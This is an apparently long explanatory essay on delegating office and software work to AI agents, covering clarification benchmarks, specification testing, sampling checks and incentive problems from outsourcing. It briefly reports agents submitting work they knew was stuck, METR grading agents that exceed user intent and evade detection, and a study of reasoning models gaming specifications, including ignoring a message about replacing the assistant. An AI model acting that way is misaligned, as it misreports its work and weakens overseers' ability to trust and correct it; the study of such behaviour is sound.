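In an early test, *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave AI models shortened descriptions of 500 software faults. The models almost never asked questions unless the prompt encouraged them to. When the researchers made asking compulsory, the answers improved results by up to 74%. Encouragement alone worked unevenly. Even when told that questions were critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none on 18% of the incomplete tasks, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any.

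Three later tests used stronger models and a wider range of work:

- Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, created 285 incomplete tasks by removing goals, limits, inputs or background.
- Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps into each of 300 database and software tasks. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work.
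- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. They told the agents to question the client before starting.

| Test and model | Success with gaps and no chance to ask | With a chance to ask | With full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 100% |
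| Trinh and colleagues, databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 39% | 91% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 9% | 69% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The rows are not comparable with each other, partly because the first two tests count a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeds. Within each row, asking questions helps the agent a great deal, but it still does much worse than with full information. The best model in the Upwork test, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the jobs after asking questions.

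The low scores in Trinh and colleagues' study come partly from a strict rule that an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. An agent that resolves each gap with that probability would resolve all four gaps in a four-gap task only about 14% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14% of the gaps in database tasks and 24% in software tasks. An agent may also notice a problem without acting on it. In 45% of one category of failures, Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

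Newer models may be better at this, since Trinh and colleagues found that a small model could be trained to ask better questions. The Upwork test used newer models, but they were told to ask questions, so it doesn't show whether they would have noticed the gaps unprompted.

How often a model asks also depends heavily on its setup. On tasks set in a simulated company, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from the same collection and found rates of 52% and 0%. How the user is described matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it the user was waiting to answer them, and 124 when they told it the user was a busy executive, but the busy executive's answers improved the work less, by 16.7 points instead of 25.6.

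Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in ordinary use, its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 13% of its stops are to clarify a vague or incomplete request. These findings suggest that the agent can to some extent recognize when it is unsure, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may be stopping at the wrong moments.

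### When an answer helps, and whether the agent understood it

Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly an answer loses its value by giving agents missing information at set points, whether or not they had asked for it. On one group of tasks, agents that never learned the true goal succeeded 40% of the time. Those that learned it a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, but those that learned it halfway through succeeded only 44% of the time. Missing inputs, such as which file to use, were worth supplying until about halfway. When agents were free to ask, those that did so first asked 43% to 50% of the way through on average, which is far too late for a question about the goal. Some of these results rest on only a handful of tasks, but the pattern makes sense because nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal.

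An agent shouldn't necessarily ask everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. A client should therefore expect questions about purpose at the beginning and about particular records later.

A recipient may misunderstand even a correct answer, or fail to apply it. After questioning the client, Li and colleagues' agents took a quiz on the requirements, while separate copies built the software. The agents still gave wrong quiz answers on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its software met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when the explanation was wrong. Much like TCS's play-back session, the quiz reveals misunderstandings with little effort, but only a dummy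 incident shows whether the recipient can apply what it has understood.

This suggests that the accounts office should explicitly tell the agent to ask questions, and have it explain the rules before it settles any invoices. The office should also mark undecided points as undecided, since "Threshold not yet set: ask the clerk" is safer than "a reasonable amount". Pu and colleagues noticed that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to guess confidently, whereas leaving the detail out sometimes prompted them to ask.

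Each answer should go into the specification. Otherwise an agent that starts every dispute afresh will ask again next week, or guess.

### A trial run

Dummy incidents are an efficient way to test a specification because the client already knows what happened. An accounts office can do the same with past invoices:

1. Choose cases that did not help to shape the instructions. Most should be random, to show how often ordinary cases go wrong. Add some rare and expensive ones, and a few with a document removed, to see whether the agent asks.
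2. Hide the expert's decision, along with any later record that gives it away, such as the payment.
3. Have the agent settle each case and give its reason, then compare both with the expert's.
4. Find the cause of each difference.
5. Revise the instructions and repeat.

The fourth step deserves the most care, because each cause needs a different remedy. The clerk should first settle the case again without seeing her old decision. If she now agrees with the agent, the difference comes from expert inconsistency. If she stands by her decision and no instruction covers the case, a rule is missing. If an instruction does cover it, the office can run the case several times and ask a fresh copy of the agent what the instruction requires. Varying results or a wrong explanation suggest an unclear rule. If the agent explains the rule correctly but doesn't follow it, it has ignored the rule. These checks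 can mislead, since an agent in the Upwork test sometimes explained a requirement wrongly and still met it. They are still better than adding a new rule after every mistake.

Suppose the office tries 40 invoices, made up of 28 random cases, 8 rare ones and 4 with the contract removed. The agent agrees with the clerk, or rightly stops to ask, in 30. The other 10 sort as follows:

| Cause | Cases | Example | Remedy |
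|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | 4 | The order was in euros and the invoice in dollars | State which day's exchange rate to use |
| Unclear rule | 3 | The agent took "in the past month" to mean since the 1st, but the clerk meant the last 30 days | Write "in the past 30 days" |
| Ignored rule | 1 | The agent couldn't find the contract and used last year's price instead of asking | Make the software reject any recommendation without a contract number |
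| Expert inconsistency | 2 | The clerk once paid a $19 overcharge without a query, but now says she should have queried it | Have the finance director confirm the $15 threshold |

Adding a rule would have fixed only four of these. The agent had already read the rule it ignored, so repeating it in capital letters might not help. The two inconsistencies were not the agent's errors, and changing the instructions to match the old decisions would have made them worse.

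Five of the differences were among the random cases. Two of those five were the inconsistencies, so the agent made 3 errors in 28 ordinary disputes. The rare cases show where the instructions are weak, but including them in the error rate would make the agent look worse than it is.

The office then runs all 40 cases again to check that the changes work and haven't caused new errors. The agent can be retested on the same cases, unlike a human contractor, who would remember the answers. But the instructions now fit those cases, so the office also needs to test new ones. One error in 28 new, randomly chosen disputes would be encouraging, although the true error rate could still be as high as about 18%. At 3 minutes to check each case and 12 to discuss each difference, the first round takes about four hours of the clerk's time. The office can stop when new batches no longer reveal new kinds of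 mistake and the error rate is low enough for delegation to save time.

### Keeping the specification up to date

A specification needs an owner who knows the work and has the authority to settle disagreements about it. In the accounts office, the clerk could own most of the rules, but changes to the payment threshold or the agent's authority would need the finance director's approval. An agent can suggest changes, but it shouldn't approve them, because it could turn one mistaken decision into a permanent rule.

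Several events should prompt the owner to look at the specification again:

- Someone answers a question that the specification did not cover.
- The clerk corrects a decision, and the cause is a missing or unclear rule.
- Something outside the specification changes, such as a contract, a department code or a supplier's billing habits.
- Nobody has used a rule for a long time.
- The AI supplier replaces or updates the model.

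TCS followed the first two in its own way, by updating an application's documents after each incident. Nothing had gone wrong with the bank's stable applications to make anyone reread their documents, so unused rules need a fixed review date. There seems to be little research on how often specifications need revising, so the office would have to learn this from how many corrections it makes.

The office should keep its test cases and run them several times on any new model before switching, because an update can make results worse on requirements that the instructions never stated. It should also remove cases whose right answer has changed, since a model that follows the current rules would fail them.

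### Losing the ability to do the work

A client that hands work over successfully may gradually lose the people who understand it. Beulen and colleagues warn that if a client's experts leave before the transition ends, their knowledge may be lost before the supplier has learned it. They also stress that the client needs its own capable staff afterwards to manage the supplier. The consultancy noventum says in *How to successfully switch IT outsourcing providers* that a client changing supplier typically no longer has the knowledge the new supplier needs, so both depend on help from the firm that is losing the contract.

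Keeping the experts on the payroll may not be enough. ABN AMRO's expert still worked for the bank, but she could say little about an application that had not needed attention for years. The accounts clerk could likewise forget how to settle difficult disputes if an agent settled them all.

Her eventual successor is a harder problem, because that person may never learn the skill. Ide models this across a whole economy. Each person spends one period as a novice and the next as an expert. Novices do routine tasks for low pay and pick up tacit knowledge from the experts they meet while doing them. When they become experts, their skill is the best they have observed or the result of their own idea, whichever is better. If machines do the routine tasks, novices meet fewer experts, and less knowledge reaches the next generation.

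In the model, experts automate more than is good for society because they gain from cheaper production immediately, while the loss falls on later generations. Novices start with no savings, so they can't pay for the training themselves.

Ide estimates the possible damage to growth with this formula:

Growth lost, in percentage points a year = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here *g* is the growth rate before automation (2%), *a* is the share of entry-level tasks automated, and *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (65%). *θ* is the spread of skill among experts (0.5), and *T* is the number of years in each career stage (20). Automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35. At 30%, the slower growth would cancel out a one-off productivity gain of 7% within 20 years.

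These are illustrations, as Ide says, and they leave out any new ideas that AI helps to produce. If AI supplies many of those ideas, growth may depend much less on what novices learn from experts. Ide also assumes in the model that every entry-level task teaches something. Copying figures from one system to another probably teaches very little, so automating it would do no harm.

Ide considers other ways the loss might be smaller. Firms might create new junior jobs after 20 years, in which case growth would recover, but the economy would still have permanently less tacit knowledge. AI assistants could give people expertise they didn't acquire as novices, but might also weaken the incentive to learn it. AI might also make today's tacit knowledge obsolete, though Ide thinks it is unlikely to do so completely.

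The model's main weakness when applied to delegation is its assumption that skills spread through contact with experts. A good specification, or a tool trained on experts' work, can also teach. The customer support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study apparently learned from their AI tool, but they still talked to customers themselves. A junior clerk who only watches an agent settle invoices gets much less practice.

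Some evidence suggests that entry-level work is shrinking. Ide cites a finding that employment of early-career workers fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose. This doesn't show that skills are disappearing; a loss of skills would take years to become visible.

The accounts office could protect itself with fairly little work. Each month, a junior colleague could settle 20 randomly chosen disputes before seeing the agent's answers, then go through the differences with the clerk. The disputes would take four hours at 12 minutes each, plus time for discussion.

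## Checking the quality of returned work

Settling 20 disputes a month would keep a junior clerk in practice, but 20 cases are too few to judge the agent by. Even if the agent got all 20 right, its true error rate could be as high as 14%. The office has to decide how many cases to check, which ones, and what each check should cover. Outsourcing clients faced the same decisions once they could no longer watch people do the work.

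### From supervision to measurement

A manager who sits near her staff sees much of how they work, but when another firm takes over, she sees mostly the finished work. Ravi Aron told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, that clients give up control in return for monitoring. A company with a back office in Chennai doesn't tell the staff there when to arrive, but it counts their errors per 1,000 documents and listens to a random sample of their phone calls.

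A service-level agreement turns such measures into targets. SourcingMag's *Reducing Operational Risk in Business Process Outsourcing* separates measures of efficiency, such as claims handled per hour, from measures of effectiveness, such as the value of credits that staff issued by mistake. The consultancy Deloitte warns that clients tend to rush to set service levels so they can close the deal, and that the resulting levels miss critical parts of the process.

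Some work has no obvious measure. Aron gives the example of analysts who report on how profitable a bank's products are. Counting their reports is misleading, because a large number may mean that nobody can combine the findings in one. Punctuality is also a poor measure, since a report can arrive on time and still not help a manager decide whether to drop a product. For more routine work, he advises choosing the one or two results that matter most to the client. A finance provider may perform 12 to 14 functions, but the client often cares mainly about whether it settles accounts accurately and on time. The client can then write acceptable limits for these results into the contract.

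It also matters who does the checking. An offshore provider agreed to check a random 12% of the transactions it processed for a large American bank, but according to Aron and Singh, the bank later found that the provider checked only 5% once the bank's representatives stopped watching. More errors went undetected, and the bank bore the cost. Paul Fielding, a consultant quoted in strategy+business's *Reining in Outsourcing Risk*, says contracts often leave vendors "in charge of checking themselves".

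### Whether monitoring improves the work

*Monitoring process quality in off-shore outsourcing* (Aron, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2008) combined a model of monitoring with a survey in several countries. A doctoral dissertation by one of its co-authors, *Studies in process quality, risk and governance in offshore outsourcing of services* (Jayanty, 2006), appears to describe the same survey. Some clients could watch a provider's work over the internet as it happened. Jayanty found that this greatly reduced moral hazard, the temptation to put in less effort when the client can't see it, and so made it practical to send more complex work abroad. This finding comes partly from a game-theoretic model fitted to the survey, so it depends on how well the model describes real providers.

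Later studies had similar findings. *Determinants Of Output Quality In Offshore Outsourcing Of Services* followed 196 processes at 13 firms for 18 months. In its preliminary results, quality was higher where the client monitored work in progress through a shared system and where it had its own manager on site. Liu and Aron (2015), in *Organizational Control, Incentive Contracts, and Knowledge Transfer in Offshore Business Process Outsourcing*, also linked better work to shared systems, as well as to codifiable processes and contracts that tied payment to quality. Clients that used these arrangements may have had better results partly because they were better managed in other ways.

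The appendix to Liu and Aron's study, *A Note on Instrumental Variables*, suggests how the payments might work. The contracts for 139 processes set the share of finished work and of work in progress that the provider had to check at random. Providers tended to exceed that share by more when more money depended on quality, with correlations of 0.50 for finished work and 0.63 for work in progress. This doesn't carry over well to AI, because a larger penalty won't make an agent check its work more carefully. The client has to arrange the extra checks.

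### Errors that show at once and errors that surface later

Aron classifies errors by how they cause harm. A direct error costs money whether or not anyone uses the result, as when a provider pays the same bill twice. The client can usually identify it and work out the loss. A carry-forward error is wrong information that does no harm until somebody bases a decision on it. If a bank analyst wrongly labels a group of customers unprofitable, the bank may stop serving them, and nobody may ever learn what that cost.

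The accounts office could encounter both kinds of error in a single dispute. Paying $671 when it owes $640 is a direct error. Charging the right amount to the wrong department is a carry-forward error, which may go unnoticed until the finance director cuts that department's budget for overspending.

Even if the client notices a carry-forward error, it may struggle to trace the cause. The provider "can point the finger back at you", Aron told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, and blame the data it received. The cause should be easier to find with an AI agent, because an office that has kept the documents the agent saw can correct the data and run the case again. If the agent still gets it wrong, the data were probably not the whole problem.

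Checking everything for carry-forward errors is expensive, but Aron's early field research suggested that most of them start in one to three tasks within a process, which he calls pivot elements. In a study of how profitable a bank's products are, the usual source was the task of matching income to products. Aron argues that the provider's managers should check these tasks and that the client should monitor the managers. The bank whose provider cut its checks from 12% to 5% would have benefited from such monitoring.

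### How many cases to sample

If a recipient gets a share *p* of cases wrong, and the client checks *n* cases chosen at random, then:

Chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The part in brackets is the chance that one case is right. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that every case in the sample is right, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of finding at least one error. The formula assumes that the sample comes from a very large number of cases and that the checker recognises every error. For a single month's 800 disputes, the chance of finding an error is slightly higher.

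| True error rate | Chance of seeing an error in 150 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance | Clerk's time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 | 1.5 hours |
| 2% | 95% | 149 | 7.5 hours |
| 1% | 78% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 | 150 hours |

A sample of 150 is therefore good for detecting a 2% error rate but nearly useless for detecting a 0.1% rate. Checking for errors that rare would take the clerk 150 hours, almost the 160 hours a month she originally spent settling every dispute.

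If a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Finding no errors in 300 cases therefore supports a rate below about 1%, but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

A checker who misses errors makes the work look better than it is. The office can estimate how many errors a checker misses by planting mistakes in seeded test cases. Suppose it plants 20 mistakes among the clerk's cases and she catches 15, or 75%. If she also finds 6 real errors, there were probably about 8 real errors in total. Because 20 is a small number, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%, which would mean roughly 7 to 12 real errors. The office must remove the planted mistakes before it pays anyone.

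### Which errors need a full check

Checking a sample measures the error rate but leaves most of the errors in place. At a 2% rate, the month's 800 disputes contain 16 errors. Checking 150 of them would find about 3 errors, and the office would pay the other 13.

Checking every case makes sense when an average error costs more than it takes to find one:

Loss per error > cost of one check / error rate

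If 12 minutes of the clerk's time costs about $15, a 3-minute check costs about $3.75. At a 2% error rate, she checks 50 cases for each error, which costs about $188. The office should therefore check every dispute in which a mistake could cost it more than that, and sample the smaller ones. At an error rate of 0.1%, the threshold rises to $3,750.

Aron similarly distinguishes between whole processes, arguing that a single mistake in accounts payable usually matters little, while one in equity research can be serious. It seems better to apply this distinction to individual cases, since one duplicate payment of $200,000 would matter a great deal to most accounts offices.

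Software can check every case for some errors with almost no extra work. It can block a second payment against the same invoice or reject a department code that no longer exists, but it can't check whether a valid code belongs to the right department. A valid code for the wrong department is a carry-forward error with no obvious cost in money, so the formula gives little help. If choosing the code turns out to be a pivot element, the clerk should check that field in every dispute and the other fields only in a sample.

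### Why AI makes sampling harder

An agent that misreads a rule may make the same mistake in every case the rule covers, whereas a tired clerk's mistakes are scattered. A random sample still gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but it can miss an uncommon kind of case. If 8 of the 800 disputes involve merged orders and the agent gets all of them wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 19% chance of including none. Checking the first 150 disputes of the month could be worse, because unusual ones may cluster at the end.

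The office should check at least one dispute of every kind, as well as a random sample. If the agent makes the same mistake in every dispute of one kind, checking one is enough to find it, and the office can then look for the others.

An agent that gets one case right may still get the next one wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

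The office settles each invoice once, so the single-try figure is closer to what it would see in a month. The lower figure shows why it shouldn't approve a whole category of disputes after one correct answer. The errors do seem to be concentrated in certain groups of variants, though. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 answers in a group (four tries at each of four variants) would be right only 61% of the time, and the models did much better than that.

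These percentages aren't estimates for ordinary office work, because Kelly and colleagues chose their original questions partly because at least one of five models had failed them, and no question required an agent to work through many steps. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so scanned invoices are worth checking more often than those that arrive as data.

Repeating a case takes little extra effort with an agent, so the office could run every dispute twice and send the clerk those where the answers differ. This would catch errors that vary between runs, but not a rule that the agent misreads the same way both times.

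Fluent writing also makes errors harder to notice. A careless contractor often leaves other signs, such as blank fields or a garbled explanation, but an agent can give a clear, confident reason for paying the wrong amount. In at least some of the sampled cases, the clerk should read the documents and decide for herself before reading the agent's recommendation.

### Using a model as the checker

A second model could check all 800 disputes for very little money, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose the agent gets 2% of cases wrong and the checker catches 80% of those errors, leaving 0.4% wrong. If half of the errors instead come from something neither model handles correctly, such as a local rule about scarce suppliers, the checker catches none of those and 80% of the rest. That leaves 1.2% of cases wrong, three times as many.

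Using a model from another supplier may help, but it won't give the checker a rule that nobody has written down. The office can measure the checker's catch rate with seeded errors, as it did for the clerk. These should include mistakes that agents have made, because invented ones may be too easy to catch.

Model graders seem more reliable on narrow questions than on overall quality. Yang and colleagues used a model to check answers against particular requirements, and its judgments nearly always matched people's. GPT-4o's judgments of how useful a reply was matched those of experienced tutors much less closely. The two results aren't directly comparable, and both come from older models. Still, the office would do better to ask a model grader "Does the contract price include delivery?" than "Is this a good decision?"

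Experts are also an imperfect standard. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), which proposes exams that an AI conducts by chat, reviews the evidence on human graders. In one study by Messer and colleagues, 28 people graded programming work with the same marking guide and hardly agreed at all. They were also inconsistent when they regraded the same work. In British clinical exams for physicians, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. The paper's case for an AI examiner benefits from stressing human weaknesses, but the studies it cites predate the proposal.

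Inconsistent experts make it hard to tell how good an agent is. In the office's trial run, the clerk disagreed with her own earlier decisions in 2 of 40 cases, so a perfect agent would have appeared wrong 5% of the time. Before the office uses her decisions to grade a model, it should have her decide some cases twice.

### Code that passes its tests

Returned work should be easiest to check in programming, because automated tests can run on every change. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and a project's maintainers want more from a pull request (a proposed code change) than passing tests.

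*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, code changes that had passed the automated checks. They were less willing when AI had written the change. The difference was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does: 146 respondents rated the AI's change lower than a person's, and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated the AI's change lower and 39 rated it higher. Developers' experience of reviewing code made no clear difference.

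This measures what developers say they would accept, so some of the gap could be prejudice. But caution about refactoring makes sense. Refactored code should behave exactly as before, so passing the tests doesn't show whether it has become easier to work with.

Maintainers also reject changes for reasons that tests are unlikely to detect. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. Some contained incorrect fixes or had not been adequately verified, but others were pointless. The maintainers closed most of them without comment. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that failed or inadequate tests accounted for only 4.1% of rejections, while 12.3% were closed automatically for inactivity. Most rejections in that study also came with no explanation.

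Acceptance isn't a reliable sign of quality either. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers accepted 73.5% of the AI's changes. Many of the changes triggered new code-quality warnings, often while removing old ones. Maintainers accepted some that triggered security warnings without any visible discussion of those warnings. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at AI-written changes that nobody had discussed, and found that the accepted and rejected ones had very similar effects on complexity, other quality problems and security weaknesses.

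Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. Other AI agents did most of the reviewing that did occur, and people often joined in only to direct an agent. In the same projects, changes written by people were more likely to be reviewed by humans alone. A company that counts reviews could therefore greatly overestimate how much its staff check.

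### Checking the result, the steps or the outcome

A client can inspect the finished work, look at how the recipient did it, or wait to see what happens. The costs below are rough guesses for the accounts office.

| What the office checks | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result | About 3 minutes a case | A wrong amount or department | A right answer reached by luck, and facts missing from the documents |
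| The steps | Perhaps 10 minutes to read an agent's full record, or almost nothing if software checks for one required step | A decision made without opening the contract | A rule that the agent followed correctly but that is wrong |
| The later outcome | Little per case, but months of waiting | Complaints, lost suppliers and errors that auditors find | Overpayments that a supplier keeps quiet about |

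Checking the steps is most useful when the client can learn little from the result. In insurance underwriting, for example, the insurer can at least see whether an AI agent read the medical report. Agents usually leave a more complete record than contractors, but someone still has to read it. The office could use software to check in every case that the agent opened the contract, and have the clerk read the full record only when she finds an error.

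Of the three, only outcomes can show that the instructions themselves are wrong. If a scarce supplier stops taking orders after several queries about small sums, every decision may still have followed the rules. As with any carry-forward error, the cause is hard to establish, because the supplier may have left for some other reason.

All of these checks assume that the recipient is trying to do the job and sometimes fails. It is harder to catch a recipient that tries to score well on the measure instead of doing the job.

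### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Checking some work properly means redoing most of it. *Determinants Of Output Quality In Offshore Outsourcing Of Services* gives the example of a provider's report on a possible merger, where the client has to do almost as much analysis as the provider did to tell whether the report meets the client's standards. Managers told the researchers that quantitative work was generally easier to inspect, while work involving persuasion, interpretation or subjective judgment was harder and required larger samples.

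If 3 minutes were not enough to judge a dispute and the accounts clerk had to settle each one again, the check would take 12 minutes, as long as doing the work herself. With another 2 minutes for rework, the office would spend 2 more minutes on each case than if it had not delegated, in addition to whatever it paid the recipient.

Checking only one dispute in five would take an average of 2.4 minutes a case, plus 0.4 minutes for rework, and save about 123 hours a month. But at a 10% error rate, the office would let through about 64 errors a month. That may be acceptable for disputes over a few dollars, but not for large ones.

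A better solution is often to ask for work that is easier to check. The agent could quote the line of the contract that justifies each payment, so that the clerk compares two sentences instead of searching a 30-page document. In a merger report, every figure could link to its source, and the client could first check the few that would change its decision. If a thorough check still takes as long as the job and an error would be expensive, the client should do the work itself and perhaps use the AI to look for mistakes.

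## When work meets the specification but not its purpose

Suppose the accounts office hires a contractor to settle its 800 disputed invoices a month and pays $5 for each case the contractor closes. The contractor sends 120 of the invoices back to the suppliers with a note asking them to check the figures, and marks those cases closed. Each return takes 3 minutes instead of the usual 12, which saves the contractor 18 hours a month. The contractor reports closing 100% of the cases, though it has settled only 680, or 85%. If the suppliers send the same invoices again, the office will have 920 disputes next month and will pay another $600 for the 120 cases it already paid to close.

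### Four explanations for the same report

The contractor is not necessarily dishonest. At least four explanations fit the report, and they call for different responses.

| Explanation | How it produces the returns | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest misreading | The contractor thinks a case is closed once it leaves the office | It describes the practice openly, and stops when corrected |
| Low effort where nobody measures | Its staff don't look for the contract or phone the buyer, because nobody counts that | The returns are mostly slow cases, and the work is better wherever the client checks |
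| Deliberate use of a gap | It knows the office wants settlements, but also that a return counts as closed | Returns rise when it is behind on its target, and its records make them hard to spot |
| Following rules to the letter | The instructions say to return any invoice without an order number, so it does, even when the order is obvious | It can point to the rule, and applies it even when that saves no time |

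Different causes can produce the same signs. A lazy clerk takes shortcuts on slow cases, but an honest one is also more likely to get stuck on them. The office can learn more by changing one thing at a time. It should start by explaining that a returned invoice isn't settled, without changing the payment terms. A contractor that had misread "closed" will then stop closing invoices by returning them. If the returns continue, the office can stop paying for them. Returns should then fall if the contractor was making them for the money, and continue if a rule requires them. It is harder to tell whether the contractor was lazy or calculating, but the difference may not matter much unless the contractor also hid what it was doing.

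METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses similar evidence to grade incidents involving AI agents. It asks how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and what it did to avoid detection.

Experiments of this kind are easier with an AI agent, because a client can repeat a case with a single detail changed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) did this with an assistant that decided which e-mails a user should read. In one version, a colleague recommended replacing the user's e-mail assistant, and in the other, the assistant for Slack, a chat program. A merely careless model would ignore the two messages equally often, so the researchers counted only the difference in how often it ignored each one.

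### Why no contract covers every case

The office could add a clause about returned invoices, but the contract would still have other gaps. Economists call a contract complete if it sets out what the recipient gets for every action in every possible situation. Ordinary agreements fall far short of this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The promise looks clear, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

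A specification can have gaps for several reasons. People can't foresee every case, and writing down all the ones they can foresee may take more work than it is worth. Some conditions, such as whether a clerk looked hard enough for a missing order, are useless in a contract because no court could verify them. The parties may also leave a point open until they know more, or one side may keep quiet about a gap because it benefits from it. For example, the contractor might have noticed before signing that a return would count as closed.

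Gaps also discourage useful work that the contract doesn't mention. *Poaching and the Misappropriation of Information* (Clemons and Hitt, 2004) explains that each party bears the full cost of such work but gets only part of the gain. Suppose the contractor could improve the office's rules at a cost of $1,000, and the improvement would be worth $1,500 to both parties together. If the contractor expects to get half, or $750, it won't make the improvement. The standard answer in economics is that the party whose unwritten decisions matter most should control whatever the contract leaves open. This is a reason to let a contractor keep some of the savings from a better rule, even if the office owns the rulebook.

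### Paying for the part that can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why a stronger incentive can make work worse. In the simplest version of their argument, a worker divides her time between a task the client can measure and one it can't:

Worker's gain = fixed wage + p × m − c(m + u)

Here *m* is the hours she spends on the measured task, *u* is the hours she spends on the unmeasured one, and *p* is what she earns for each measured hour. The effort cost *c* depends only on her total hours, so the two tasks are perfect substitutes to her. Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one leaves *c* unchanged and earns her *p*, so she will move every hour, however small *p* is.

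If *p* is zero, she has no reason to prefer either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage, so she divides her time as the client asks. Suppose she will work 100 hours for that wage, and each useful result takes one hour to find out why the figures differ and one hour to close the case. She spends 50 hours on each task and produces 50 results. If the client then starts paying for closing cases, she might work 130 hours, but she would spend them all on closing cases and produce nothing useful.

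The invoice contractor has the same incentive. At $5 a case, it earns $25 an hour by settling disputes in 12 minutes each and $100 an hour by returning them in 3. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give two everyday examples. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, and mechanics paid for each completed repair may recommend unnecessary repairs.

The simple version exaggerates, because most people take some pride in their work and the tasks are rarely perfect substitutes. If the contractor can't close a case without reading the contract, paying for closed cases also pays for reading. The office could therefore count a case as settled only when its record includes an agreed amount and the reason for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else, so that pay for the measured tasks doesn't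 draw effort away from the rest.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs had a goal of seeing patients within 14 days, and it used reported waits as one factor in managers' awards and raises. In 2014, the department's inspector general reviewed the cases of 226 patients at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix. Local managers had reported that these patients waited an average of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the true average was 115. About 1,700 other veterans were waiting but were not on the official list.

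The inspector general described one trick in which schedulers found the next open appointment and recorded that date as the one the patient wanted, which made the wait appear to be zero days. In a national audit the same year, 13% of the scheduling staff interviewed said someone had told them to enter a date other than the one the patient had asked for. Those staff were following instructions. Whoever gave the instructions may have been gaming the target, but the records would look the same if they weren't.

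### How outsourcing clients protect themselves

Clemons and Hitt distinguish three ways a provider can take advantage of a client. Shirking means putting in too little effort when the client can't easily judge the result. Hold-up means demanding better terms once the client depends on the provider, as the insurance claims processor did when it raised its price by 65%. Poaching means using information from the contract for some other purpose, at the client's expense.

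Monitoring and incentive pay can reduce shirking, and clear rules for future prices can reduce hold-up. Poaching is harder to prevent because nobody can take information back once the contract ends. Clemons and Hitt give the example of Priceline, which worked with other travel sites to enter the market quickly. Those sites learned much more about its technology than its patent disclosed, and some became its competitors. A written specification increases this risk, since it puts years of an expert's knowledge into a document that a contractor can copy. The accounts office's list of which suppliers it can't do without, for instance, would interest a rival.

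In *Just Right Outsourcing*, Aron, Clemons and Reddi (2005) argue that clients can reduce opportunism by redesigning the flow of work and dividing it among several vendors. A second vendor provides a comparison as well as a fallback. If one contractor returns 15% of invoices and another, working on a random selection of the same disputes, returns 2%, the office knows to investigate the difference. But the comparison doesn't help if both contractors are paid per closed case and discover the same shortcut.

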